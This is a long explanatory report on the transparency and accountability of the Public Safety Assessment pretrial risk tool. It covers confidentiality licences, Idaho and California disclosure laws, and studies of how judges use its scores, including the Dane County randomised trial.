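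Utah's courts acted as though they were free to disclose information about the PSA. In November 2019 a reporter at MuckRock, a news organisation that specialises in public-records requests, asked them for everything they had on the tool. Utah's Administrative Office of the Courts sent its signed agreement with Arnold Ventures, training materials and a consultant's contract, and described the tool's workings as "all publicly available".

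The current online licence from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) has no confidentiality clause in its terms for courts, and APPR now makes transparency a core requirement. A court that left a person's nine answers off the assessment report would be breaking the rules. But the court terms do not expressly cancel older signed agreements, and some early users may never have amended theirs. The confidentiality clause in those older agreements probably restrains nobody in practice, although a cautious court lawyer might still want a letter from the foundation before answering a broad request.

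The licence also lets the foundation demand a court's implementation records on 21 days' notice. If the foundation is not satisfied, it can order the court to stop using the PSA's name within seven days. It can also end a court's permission to use the tool "for any reason or no reason at all". The licence gives the court no matching right to inspect the foundation's development files.

### What a records law can reach

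Even when no contract requires secrecy, a court may have no legal duty to disclose records about a risk tool. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the federal courts, and many state records laws exempt state courts in whole or in part. Legislators wrote these laws mainly for executive agencies. A county sheriff might therefore have to disclose a risk tool's manual when the local court does not, even though the court uses the tool to decide whom to release before trial.

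Private ownership causes a different problem. Records laws generally don't reach a vendor directly, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out, so the public can get only what the vendor has given the government. In Utah, for example, the reporter had asked for training data and validation studies. The courts replied that Arnold Ventures had validated the PSA nationally, that the reporter would have to get information about that study from Arnold Ventures, and that nobody had yet validated the tool in Utah. The courts seem to have been open about everything they held, but they didn't hold the derivation.

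The Utah reply also shows that the published weights leave out part of the process. The courts' case-management system searches state and federal databases for the facts behind each score. If it can't match a person to a fingerprint-based identification number, or gets an out-of-state record it doesn't recognise, it produces no score. These precautions are sensible, but they are rules in a local program, and a mistake in that program could give someone the wrong criminal history. The reporter had asked for code. Utah's reply was that the PSA "isn't 'software'", which is a fair description of the table of points but not of the system that fills it in. The attachments listed in the reply did not include any code.

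A trade-secret claim is another way to resist disclosure. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The PSA's points no longer qualify because the foundation published them. Its unpublished coefficients and cleaning rules conceivably could, although it would be odd for a charity that gives the tool away to claim that they have commercial value. The Santa Clara agreement reserved trade-secret rights without identifying a specific secret.

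None of these barriers comes from technical complexity. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* counts the PSA among relatively simple tools, and a competent statistician could follow the derivation files if the foundation released them.

### Telling one defendant, or telling everyone

Judges who face a secrecy claim often compromise by ordering the owner to show its material to the defence and forbidding the defence to pass it on. Many legal scholars support these protective orders, but Bloch-Wehba argues that they fail everyone who isn't a party to the case.

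Her best example concerns DNA software. New York City's crime laboratory had used its own program in more than 1,300 cases, by its own estimate, without showing the source code to a single defendant. Kevin Johnson, whom police arrested in 2015 after finding two guns in an apartment, asked to see it. A federal judge ordered the city to hand over the code, and Johnson's expert concluded that the program's accuracy "should be seriously questioned". But a protective order covered the code, so much of the expert's report stayed sealed. Other people whom the program had helped to convict could not read it until ProPublica, a news outlet, went to court in 2017 and the city gave up its claim. (Bloch-Wehba represented ProPublica in the case.)

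The same thing could happen with the PSA's derivation. Suppose a court let one defence lawyer examine the cleaning rules, and the lawyer's expert found that a different treatment of blank records would cut the weight for a pending charge from 3 to 2. That finding would matter to a large share of the people courts score each year, but under a protective order only the lawyer's client would benefit.

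Bloch-Wehba proposes two ways around this, one of them constitutional. The press and public have a First Amendment right to attend many criminal proceedings, and judges decide whether the right applies by asking whether the proceeding has traditionally been open and whether openness helps it work well. Federal appeals courts have applied a presumption of openness to bail hearings. She argues that hiding the method behind a bail decision defeats the purpose of letting people watch the hearing. Her argument works well for a score report or a local grid, which the judge uses. It is harder to extend to a 2013 spreadsheet that no one in the courtroom, including the judge, has seen.

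She also proposes that governments bargain harder. A 2019 Washington State bill would have banned nondisclosure terms in contracts for automated decision systems and required that outsiders be able to audit the systems. The PSA's history suggests that bargaining can work, since the foundation dropped its demand for confidentiality without any court forcing it to. Courts that received the tool for free may not have seen themselves as customers who could negotiate terms.

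Knowing the PSA's rules gives defendants little scope to "game" it, a risk Bloch-Wehba acknowledges for some systems. Nobody can change their age or past convictions after an arrest, and a person who learns that missing court adds points has one more reason to turn up.

### Idaho opens the builder's files

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically about transparency in pretrial risk tools, according to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The sponsor, Republican state representative Greg Chaney, had heard news reports about bias in these tools. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, Chaney said that companies claimed trade secrets while their models influenced bail and sentences, and "you don't get to know how they're doing it".

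Chaney first wanted more than transparency, and the original bill required any tool to be "free of bias". Opponents in committee asked whether such a strict rule would block reforms meant to get poor people out of jail. Chaney was willing to accept that and said he would rather have no tools than biased ones. But he then moved the *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which replaced the bill's operative text with disclosure duties. He hoped that watchdogs would find any bias once they could see how the tools worked.

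The change made the law weaker but possible to obey. As the earlier comparison showed, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates across those groups. If the law had required tools to be "free of bias" without defining bias, a county's only safe choice would have been to use none.

Civil-liberties and small-government groups both backed the bill. The ACLU of Idaho supported it but asked for stronger requirements in *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019). KTVB reported that the group's policy director told legislators that pretrial tools "cannot avoid racial bias". *House Bill 118* (Haunschild, 2019), an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, rated the bill favourably for opening government activity to the public. The final version passed the Senate 33–0 and the House 60–0 (LegiScan, *ID H0118*, 2019) and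 took effect on 1 July 2019.

The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026) requires everything the builder used to build or validate a tool to be "open to public inspection, auditing, and testing". Later records and written policies on how the tool is used and validated must also be open. If a court has considered a tool in a criminal case, either side may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Builders and users may not claim trade secrecy or other intellectual property protections to block discovery of the builder's materials in a lawsuit or prosecution.

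Idaho is not one of the four states that use the PSA statewide. If an Idaho county used it, the first of these duties would cover nearly everything missing from the public account of how the PSA was derived, including the coefficients and the case records. The right to review one's own score would add little, because the PSA report already lists the nine answers.

The law's definition, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 19-1910* (2019), covers a process that scores people "in order to make recommendations as to bail" or release conditions, including by means of a grid. The PSA with a local matrix fits that description, but a county that showed judges only the scores might argue that its process makes no recommendations. The law also covers only written policies, so a committee that never recorded why it put a cell at Level 4 has nothing to disclose.

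The ban on trade-secret claims is narrower than some descriptions suggest. It applies to discovery, the exchange of evidence in a court case, and does not expressly extend to a reporter's records request. The law also doesn't name an official to enforce it, set a penalty, or specify who must produce files that a private builder keeps in another state. An Idaho judge could presumably refuse to consider a score until the builder complied, but the law doesn't require that.

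The law also requires no reports, so there is no official count of the builders who have opened their files or the people who have asked to see them. It was still in the state code in 2026. The unanimous vote is good evidence that transparency was politically easy once the bias rule was gone, but not that anyone has audited a tool since.

### California asks for local results

California's law of the same year focuses more on whether a tool works locally than on how its developers built it. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page, Senate Bill 36 (SB 36) gave pretrial agencies until 1 July 2021 to validate any risk tool they used, and requires them to revalidate it at least every three years. Agencies must also publish each tool's line items, scoring and weights, details of how staff score each item, and all their validation studies.

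The duty to publish weights changed little for the PSA, because its weights were already public. The duty to validate is more demanding, because a California agency that never checks its scores against local outcomes is breaking the law, while APPR only recommends local validation. Utah had not done it when it answered the reporter in 2019.

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) also requires agencies to make sure, before choosing a tool, that they would be able to publish the required information about it. This avoids what happened in San Francisco, where a court signed an agreement that limited what it could say and then had to ask for permission to speak. A vendor that insists on keeping its weights secret can still offer its tool, but a California pretrial agency can't lawfully choose it.

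| | Idaho law | California law | APPR's rules for PSA users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open to inspection | Agency must publish them | Already public |
| Records behind the weights | Open to inspection | No duty to publish | No right to see them |
| Local validation | Records open, but no duty to validate | Required at least every three years | Recommended |
| Secrecy claims | Barred in court discovery | Agency must choose a tool whose weights it can publish | Foundation keeps its rights in the tool |
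| Oversight | No one named | Judicial Council lists agencies that comply | Foundation may audit the court |

California also requires the Judicial Council to publish a yearly report on release outcomes and potential bias, and to keep a list of agencies that have met the validation and transparency rules. One such report (Judicial Council of California, 2024) lists eight counties with the PSA, including Los Angeles, Sacramento and Alameda. Another (Judicial Council of California, 2024) covers the release-conditions framework at each pilot site, so readers can compare local grids without filing a request in each county. The budget law requires further reports on the state's pretrial programme, and *Pretrial Release Program* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) contains the third.

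A Californian defendant can therefore find out more than most defendants about what a score has meant locally, but not why the developers gave three points to a pending charge. Idaho law provides access to the builder's files but doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the tool on Idahoans. The two laws would complement each other, but neither state has both.

### The case for open science

Brandon Garrett and Megan Stevenson want risk tools to follow the standard, now accepted by many scientists, of publishing data and methods along with conclusions. In *Open Risk Assessment* (2020), they observe that a tool's developers may disclose what information it uses but withhold the methods, the validation data and the assumptions that separate "high" risk from "low". This describes the PSA fairly closely, although its cut-offs are public and only the reasons for them are missing.

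Garrett and Stevenson's main example is a tool for federal prisons that Congress required in the First Step Act, a 2018 law that lets some prisoners earn earlier release. Unlike the PSA, the tool had a public owner and a statute behind it. They nonetheless found several key assumptions that outsiders could not verify or that the government had not adequately supported. The problems included the thresholds for each risk level and the validation data. Private ownership therefore only partly explains why tools are undocumented, since public agencies also leave out the steps that a critic would most like to check.

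They contrast this with the way many government agencies make rules, by publishing a draft and inviting comments. That process suits the local matrix better than it suits the weights. A county could post its proposed matrix with a reason for each level and wait a month for replies. A public defender might reply that frequent meetings would make clients lose their jobs. The county could keep the meetings, but its reason would be on record.

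For the weights, the foundation could start by publishing the coefficients, cleaning rules and analysis code in a modest technical report. It could also publish an invented dataset with the same columns as the real one, so that other researchers could run the code and see how each rule affects the points. The original case records would be harder to share, and the agencies that supplied them would probably accept no more than supervised access for approved researchers.

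Publishing the method used to develop the tool would let outsiders use evidence to argue for a better version, instead of only reporting that the present one works moderately well. A judge may still not care how the developers built the tool, because counties can already test it.

### Who can use what is published

Disclosure can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Idaho's law opens "data" to public inspection and contains no exception for privacy. Applied literally to the PSA, it would open hundreds of thousands of case histories, including those of people who were never convicted, and removing names would not reliably prevent people from being identified. Other privacy laws might block such a release, but Idaho's legislators did not settle whether they do.

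In 2019, Utah's courts said they made all completed PSAs available through Xchange, their online records service. Outsiders could therefore look up the risk score of someone who had not been tried, but not the method that produced the tool's weights. An employer who found a 5 in an applicant's file would probably not know that most people with that score come to court. Holding the tool's makers to account requires publishing facts about the tool, but it doesn't require publishing facts about accused people.

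Somebody also has to pay for audits. A public defender's office with no statistician can make little use of a right to audit. The Los Angeles and San Francisco studies both required a lot of manual work on the records before analysis could start. The Judicial Council of California's *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023) calls for resources to improve data from every part of the justice system and to help counties that want research on adjusting their tools.

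The law's drafters in the California Legislature partly anticipated this. An agency may work with the Judicial Council on its validation, and if it lacks recent local data, it may use data from a similar place in California. This keeps the law affordable for a small county but makes the validation less accurate. Two California counties would probably differ less than Kentucky and Los Angeles do, but a rate based on another county's data could still mislead a judge, even if the agency complied with the law.

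Lawyers also have little time. One who met the client minutes before the hearing can check the nine answers but can't commission a study. This is why Bloch-Wehba wants the public, and not only defendants, to have access. A newspaper or university can spend a year on an audit and publish it, and any lawyer can then cite the results at a hearing.

If such an audit shows that a weight fits a county badly, the judge can rely less on the score and the county can stop using the PSA, but only the foundation can change the weight. The foundation may tolerate criticism, since it helped pay for Wang and colleagues' study, but courts were still using the same points years after that study appeared.

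## What judges do with the scores and who answers for the decision

A judge who doubts one of the PSA's weights can rely on the score less, but nobody else can tell whether that happened unless the judge explains the ruling. Explanations are also the usual way to hold a judge to account. Faddoul and colleagues write that, without a risk tool, the judge justifies the decision to the accused person, who can clear up misunderstandings and challenge it, and an appeal court can review it. They argue that the PSA weakens this process because a person can't easily challenge a ruling that follows a recommendation whose basis is unpublished.

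### Reasons, challenge and review

First the judge has to give reasons, then the defence has to be able to contest them, and finally a higher court has to be able to check the result.

| Step | What the PSA report and published tables offer | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives reasons | The scores, the nine answers and the recommendation | Local outcome rates for those scores |
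| The defence contests them | The points and cut-offs, so a lawyer can recalculate the scores | How the developers chose the points; why the committee chose the release level |
| A higher court reviews the ruling | The report, plus whatever the judge said | How much the score counted |

Suppose a judge orders two meetings a month for the 22-year-old from the earlier example and explains that the assessment showed a high risk of a new arrest. This explains little unless the judge knows how often local people with that score are arrested again. The defence lawyer can recalculate the score or argue that this client is an exception, but would need the developers' coefficients to argue that a pending charge should add 2 points instead of 3. If the judge names the score as one of five considerations, an appeal court can't tell whether the other four would have led to the same order.

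Publishing the PSA's weights does little for someone who has no lawyer and first hears the score in the courtroom. The ACLU complains in slides on a Kansas court's website that people have no lawyer when staff assess them, no clear right to one at the first bail hearing and no chance to review the assessment beforehand. These are an advocacy group's complaints about risk tools in general, and APPR advises courts to give PSA scores to both sides.

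The duty to give reasons can also be one-sided. New Jersey judges must explain a decision that departs from the recommendation. Faddoul and colleagues point out that an early draft of California's Senate Bill 10, a 2018 bail law that voters later rejected, had a similar rule, but legislators removed it before passing the bill. Such a rule creates a useful record of disagreements with the tool, but it also makes accepting the recommendation less work than rejecting it. The tool's undocumented choices matter most when the judge accepts its recommendation. New Jersey partly avoids this problem by also requiring written reasons for every detention order.

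### Judges' own reasoning is hidden too

A published grid can be defended on the grounds that judges never wrote down their own thresholds, and the same defence applies to the scores. A judge may cite the seriousness of the charge when the real influence was the person's manner, or the judge's last bad experience with a similar case. Nobody can rerun a hearing with one fact changed to see whether the ruling changes, but anyone can change one input to the PSA and recalculate the scores in a minute.

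This is a good answer to the claim that the PSA has made bail hearings more obscure overall, but a weaker defence of leaving the derivation unpublished. The score adds to the judge's private reasoning rather than replacing it, and how the judge combines the two is as hidden as before. People in the courtroom can also respond to a judge's mistaken belief. If the judge thinks the accused has no job, the lawyer can call the employer, but nobody at the hearing can explain why a pending charge adds 3 points.

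A mistaken weight in the PSA affects defendants in every court that uses it, while a judge's mistaken belief affects only that judge's cases. But the foundation could correct the weight everywhere with one revision, which nobody can do with judges' beliefs. This is a reason to prefer a formula to intuition only if somebody can find the mistake.

### What judges say and what they do

The most quoted evidence that judges use the scores is a survey in which 80 per cent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informs their release decisions. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a web survey of 171 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions that used the tool. More than half of the judges found the PSA useful, and a third saw the loss of their own discretion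 as a weakness.

Only some of the 171 respondents were judges, so the 80 per cent describes a fairly small group. A judge who read the report and disagreed with it could also truthfully say that the PSA "informs" a decision. Bechtel and colleagues summarise a separate interview study in which judges did not fully understand the PSA and wanted to know more about each person before deciding.

A San Francisco deputy public defender told Faddoul and colleagues in an interview that judges there followed "do not release" recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. This is one lawyer's estimate, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that the recommendation changed the rulings. Charges such as murder and robbery triggered that recommendation automatically in San Francisco, and judges would probably have detained many of those people anyway. The public defender's office also said that more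 people were getting out of jail because of the PSA.

Bechtel and colleagues studied 8,486 people in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018, and found that judges' decisions matched the recommendations of pretrial staff 53 per cent of the time. Judges detained 45 per cent of the 6,619 people staff recommended detaining, and agreed with 81 per cent of staff recommendations for release.

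The 53 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often judges follow the PSA, because the county's matrix had no option to recommend detention and staff added those recommendations themselves. Staff recommended detention for 52 per cent of people with the lowest failure-to-appear (FTA) score. Judges who rejected that advice may have decided more in line with the scores than the staff did. Judges detained 14 per cent of people with a new-criminal-activity (NCA) score of 1, and the share rose steadily to 71 per cent at a score of 6. That doesn't prove that the scores caused the detentions, since judges look at the same criminal records used to calculate the scores.

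The study also followed 1,575 released people whose cases had ended. Judges had released 1,167 of them against staff advice, and 83 per cent of those had no new arrest. Among the people whom staff had recommended for release, the figure was 93 per cent. Once the researchers took the PSA scores and a few other facts into account, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so the staff recommendation seems to have added little to what the scores already showed. (The paper's findings on the seriousness of the charge are unreliable. One table lists 5,505 felony cases and 2,824 misdemeanours, and another has the two numbers the other way round.)

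Judges in Kentucky departed from the advice in the opposite direction, releasing fewer low-risk and moderate-risk people than recommended. The state made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, two years before it adopted the PSA, so the evidence concerns an older tool. Megan Stevenson, who co-wrote *Open Risk Assessment*, studied the results. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these groups rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

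Alex Albright studied the same change, under which the state advised judges not to set money bail for lower-risk people. Yacoby and colleagues cite Albright's 2019 paper, among others, for the finding that judges respond to recommendations more punitively when the defendant is Black, which widens racial disparities. This can happen even if the scores treat everyone alike, because the difference comes from which defendants' recommendations judges override.

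Judges in Kentucky were stricter than the advice, while judges in the south-eastern county were more lenient. This may be partly because the advice was mild in Kentucky and severe in the south-eastern county, and judges in both places kept much of their usual practice.

Judges may also use the scores only in some cases. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four criminal courts in different regions during 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of bond hearings. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), the judges said they relied on scores to get through lower-stakes cases quickly. If that is typical, the scores have the most influence in the cases that get the least attention and that lawyers are least likely to appeal.

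### The Dane County trial

Counts of agreement can't show what a judge would have done without the score. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by withholding the report from the judge in half of its cases. The report contained the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff scored every case but gave the judge the report only if the case number ended in an even digit. As Imai and colleagues explain, a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and prosecutors couldn't influence the number, so the split was essentially random.

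A comparison of the years before and after the county introduced the PSA would have been much harder to interpret. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, list other changes the county made at about the same time, including faster first hearings, more text reminders and more citations in place of arrests, any of which could affect how many people miss court. A before-and-after study in Lucas County, Ohio, found fewer missed court dates and fewer new arrests once the PSA was in use, but that design can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes.

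The first results cover 1,891 people and include only each person's first arrest in the study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations that staff calculated for every case, including those where the judge never saw them. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
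|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (release on a promise to return) | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

When the judge did not see the recommendations, the judge's decisions still matched 70 per cent of them. A high rate of agreement, like the one the San Francisco defender described, is therefore weak evidence of deference. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

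The overall share of people who had to post cash hardly changed. The judge chose a signature bond 705 times out of 943 without the printout and 705 times out of 948 with it, so stricter decisions for some people offset more lenient ones for others. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail decisions varied noticeably less when the judge had the printout. Consistency was one of the reformers' goals, although consistent decisions can still be wrong.

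The final results, which cover all 30 months, show the same shift towards the recommendations. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for people with an NCA score of 5, the same score as the 22-year-old in the example.

| People with an NCA score of 5 | Report available | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
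| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

When the report was available, about 13 more of every 100 people with this score had to post cash. None of them could have known the report made the difference, because the hearing would have looked the same either way. An appeal court can't detect the effect either, because it reviews one case at a time and the effect is visible only when hundreds of cases are compared.

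The trial may slightly understate the PSA's influence. A single judge heard the cases in the first set of results, saw the printout in half of them, and could have learned to guess its contents in the rest. Ben-Michael and colleagues add that the judge sometimes had some of the same facts even without the printout. Relying on one judge also makes it hard to predict how others would respond.

### Whether the decisions improved

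The changes in bail did not improve results. In the final data, 28 per cent of people in the group with reports were arrested again, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They conclude that the PSA did no harm but did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for.

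They offer two explanations and call both a best guess. First, people in Dane County with high FTA scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about five people in 100 would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter condition such as low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would have helped little, because the judge's choice wouldn't have changed how the other 95 behaved.

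Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the printout helped the judge choose the right people for cash bail. They count it as an error to give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested, or to require cash from someone who would have avoided arrest on a signature bond. Researchers can observe only the first kind of error, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond.

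The random split avoids this problem because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond or needless cash bail. The records show how many got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. If that share is one point higher in one group, the share who got needless cash bail must be about one point lower. The counts Imai and colleagues published for new arrests show how this works.

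| Out of 100 cases | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4 | 53.1 |

The visible error, shown in the first row, fell by 1.1 per 100 cases, and needless cash bail fell from 53.1 to 52.4. Together, that is fewer than two errors avoided per 100 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated records and a more refined calculation, and also found no significant improvement.

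The researchers then asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. No case in the trial was decided that way, but they lacked outcomes only for people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, about 8 per cent of the total. They calculated the range of results that those missing outcomes allow. Even with that uncertainty, automatic decisions would have imposed clearly more needless cash bail than the judge did, with no significant reduction in the other error.

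Which system is better depends on how bad each error is. The judge deciding alone did better than automatic decisions if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and automatic decisions did not come out ahead at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, put the threshold at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. So for violence, the judge did better even if a needless cash bail is only about a third as bad as a signature bond that ends in a violent arrest.

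This result compares the judge's decisions with Dane County's recommendations, not with the PSA's scores alone, so it doesn't show that judges predict better than the scores. The county's recommendation called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in 25 per cent. A local committee had set the threshold at a score of 5, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer needless cash bails. The researchers describe these results as an illustration of their method on interim data, but they are still a warning to any county that wants judges to follow its grid more closely.

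The researchers also looked for cases where the printout might help. The best rule they found was to provide it only when a person had the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. Compared with never providing it, that rule would avoid about one error in 100 cases.

Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. Only about 400 of the 1,891 people were women, so this is at most a reason to study the question further.

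### Explaining the score to judges

If judges gain little from a bare score, a fuller explanation might help. Yacoby and colleagues tested one kind of explanation with eight sitting state judges, who averaged 16 years of experience and all came from districts that used the PSA. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call, thinking aloud while deciding invented cases based on real ones from Iowa.

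The judges first saw a person's record, scores and recommendation, and made a decision. They then saw a list of single changes to the record that would have changed the recommendation. For the 22-year-old in the example, the list might include being a year older. The list shows how close someone is to a cut-off, and a judge who sees that being a year older would change the recommendation might reasonably trust it less.

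The lists changed no one's decision. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they set the changes aside, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The paper takes its title from this objection, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Coaching didn't help. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the reason, since lawyers learn to ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not if the defendant had been someone else.

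Eight judges are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it is hard to dismiss because all eight reacted alike. The experiment tested only one format of explanation, which didn't tell judges how many people with a given score miss court or why a pending charge is worth 3 points. A defence lawyer could also use the same list to argue, in the judge's own terms, that a client narrowly missed a more lenient recommendation.

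### What courts have required

The leading American case on a secret risk formula, *State v. Loomis*, concerns a prison sentence, not bail. According to *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2019), a man told the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he couldn't review the basis of a COMPAS risk assessment that had informed his sentence, because the company that made the tool treated it as proprietary. He argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't check whether the tool relied on improper factors.

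The court rejected his appeal in 2016 but restricted the use of the scores. A COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a score must carry written warnings, including one that the company doesn't disclose how it weighs the facts. The court thought it important that the man could at least check the answers about himself.

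The PSA meets that standard easily, since the accused person can check both the answers and the weights. *Loomis* is therefore a poor precedent for anyone who wants to see how the weights were derived. The written warnings are also of limited use, because a judge learns from them to be careful but not how wrong a score might be. The rule about independent reasons is more promising, because a bail judge who had to justify two meetings a month without citing the score would give the defence something to answer. But a judge can nearly always find other reasons, and the record would still not show whether the score changed the decision.

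New Jersey's *Mercedes* ruling on charge-based recommendations applied a similar limit to bail. In *State v. S.N.*, also from 2018, the state's Supreme Court told appeals courts to overturn a detention ruling only for an abuse of discretion, such as relying on an improper factor or ignoring a relevant one. These rules help a defendant whose judge cites only the recommendation, but they are harder to use when the recommendation is one of several reasons, because an appeals court can't tell how much it counted.

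The state's courts have also expanded the evidence the defence receives. *State v. Robinson* (2017) required prosecutors who ask for detention to hand over the police reports behind their account of the crime. But a rule like this covers only material prosecutors have, which doesn't include the PSA's development files.

A lawsuit might have forced the foundation to hand over those files. June Rodgers sued it in New Jersey after her son was killed in 2017. According to her complaint, the killer was a man a state judge had released a few days earlier under the new system. She argued that the PSA was a defective product. Under product liability law, a maker can owe damages for a dangerous defect without proof of carelessness. In the suit, her lawyers could also have demanded documents about the tool's design.

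A federal judge dismissed *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* in 2019, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2020. The appeals court held that the PSA was not a product, because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and because a formula that offers information and recommendations is not a physical good or similar to one. The court added that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns. The opinion is not binding precedent, but it makes similar claims elsewhere less attractive.

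American law also protects judges from damages claims over their rulings, so someone harmed by a mistaken release, or jailed for months because of a badly chosen weight, usually can't recover money from the judge. Under the reasoning in *Rodgers*, they can't recover it from the tool's maker as a manufacturer either. Appeals are therefore the main remedy, which makes the gaps in the record more serious.

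### One wrong entry in San Francisco

In 2017 San Francisco released a man whom the PSA had rated low risk, and he was later accused of murder. Faddoul and colleagues cite the case as an example of how mistakes in manual data entry produce inaccurate scores. They say the law still held the judge accountable for the release, but the public blamed the tool.

A single entry can have this much effect. Suppose the 22-year-old in the example had served a month in jail and staff missed it. That item is worth 2 NCA points, so the omission would lower the total from 9 to 7 and the score from 6 to 5. In New Jersey, a 6 normally leads to a recommendation against release, while this person's 5 leads to a meeting and a call every other week.

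After such a mistake, everyone involved can point to someone else. The staff member entered one wrong answer but didn't decide to release the defendant. The foundation can say that the formula correctly added up the answers entered, although the formula's designers decided that one answer could be worth 2 points. The judge can say that the assessment looked reassuring and that checking it was someone else's job. The prosecutor, who usually has the same copy of the defendant's criminal record, might have caught the mistake but didn't.

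Because the PSA's scoring rules are public, anyone with the report and the criminal record can find a wrong entry and correct the score. The court can then trace the mistake and change its practice, for instance by having a second person check the record before the hearing. Comparing the report with the record would not reveal a badly chosen weight, because every answer on the report would be correct.

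The inquiry also began only because someone died. If staff had made the opposite mistake and recorded a jail sentence the person never received, that person might have stayed in jail until trial, and nobody would have found out that they would have come to court if released.

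## Whether unexplained scores inflate belief in prediction

People are more likely to look for mistakes in a score if they doubt it, and Faddoul and colleagues argue that the PSA's opacity discourages doubt. In their view, judges and many policymakers misunderstand what the algorithm can do because they can't see why a pair of scores leads to a particular recommendation. They write that this contributes to an "artificial intelligence" mythology that overstates the power of prediction tools.

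If unexplained scores do inflate belief in prediction, poor documentation does harm beyond the individual case. A county that took a score of 6 to mean a defendant was almost certain to miss court or be arrested again might detain people it would otherwise release, and might see no need to test the scores on local cases. But the claim is about what people believe, so nobody can check it by examining the tool.

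### The interviews behind the claim

Faddoul and colleagues read earlier research and interviewed five people: a San Francisco deputy public defender, a computer scientist who studies risk tools, a policy director at the ACLU of California, and two people with past convictions. They didn't interview a judge or a legislator, although the claim is about what judges and policymakers misunderstand.

The two people with convictions also did a card-sorting exercise. They named the kinds of information they thought would predict whether someone comes to court or reoffends, and then looked at cards showing the PSA's factors and facts that courts use elsewhere. They mostly chose things a court could learn only by talking to the person, such as mental health and the quality of their relationships. One named age, the only PSA factor that either mentioned without prompting. The exercise did not measure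 how accurate they thought the PSA was.

The researchers used two frameworks in their analysis. The handoff model is a way to compare who does what before and after a machine takes over part of a task. The Ethical OS Toolkit is a set of questions for technology designers, including how they will push back against "a blind preference for automation". That question is based on the assumption that the preference exists, so answering it can't show whether judges or voters have it.

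The ACLU director came closest to supporting the claim, saying that risk assessment "sounds like a silver bullet" but that there was "a lot of education to do". This is one advocate's impression, and in the quoted remark the director didn't blame anything the foundation had left unpublished. Nobody in the study estimated how often the PSA is right, so the study did not measure belief. Its claim about mythology is a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

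### An older idea about numbers

Even before the PSA, people suspected that numbers persuade more than they should. In a 2012 essay on big data, danah boyd and Kate Crawford used the word "mythology" for the belief that large datasets offer a higher form of knowledge, with an aura of truth and objectivity. Simmons, in a 2018 law review article on algorithms in criminal justice, describes a similar tendency to overrate what machines decide, called automation bias. An engineer warned in 1996 that it was tempting to trust "the magic of computers". Simmons also reports a worry specific to courts, that a formula can give group statistics a "scientific" veneer and lead a judge to give too little weight to facts about the individual, such as a year of sobriety.

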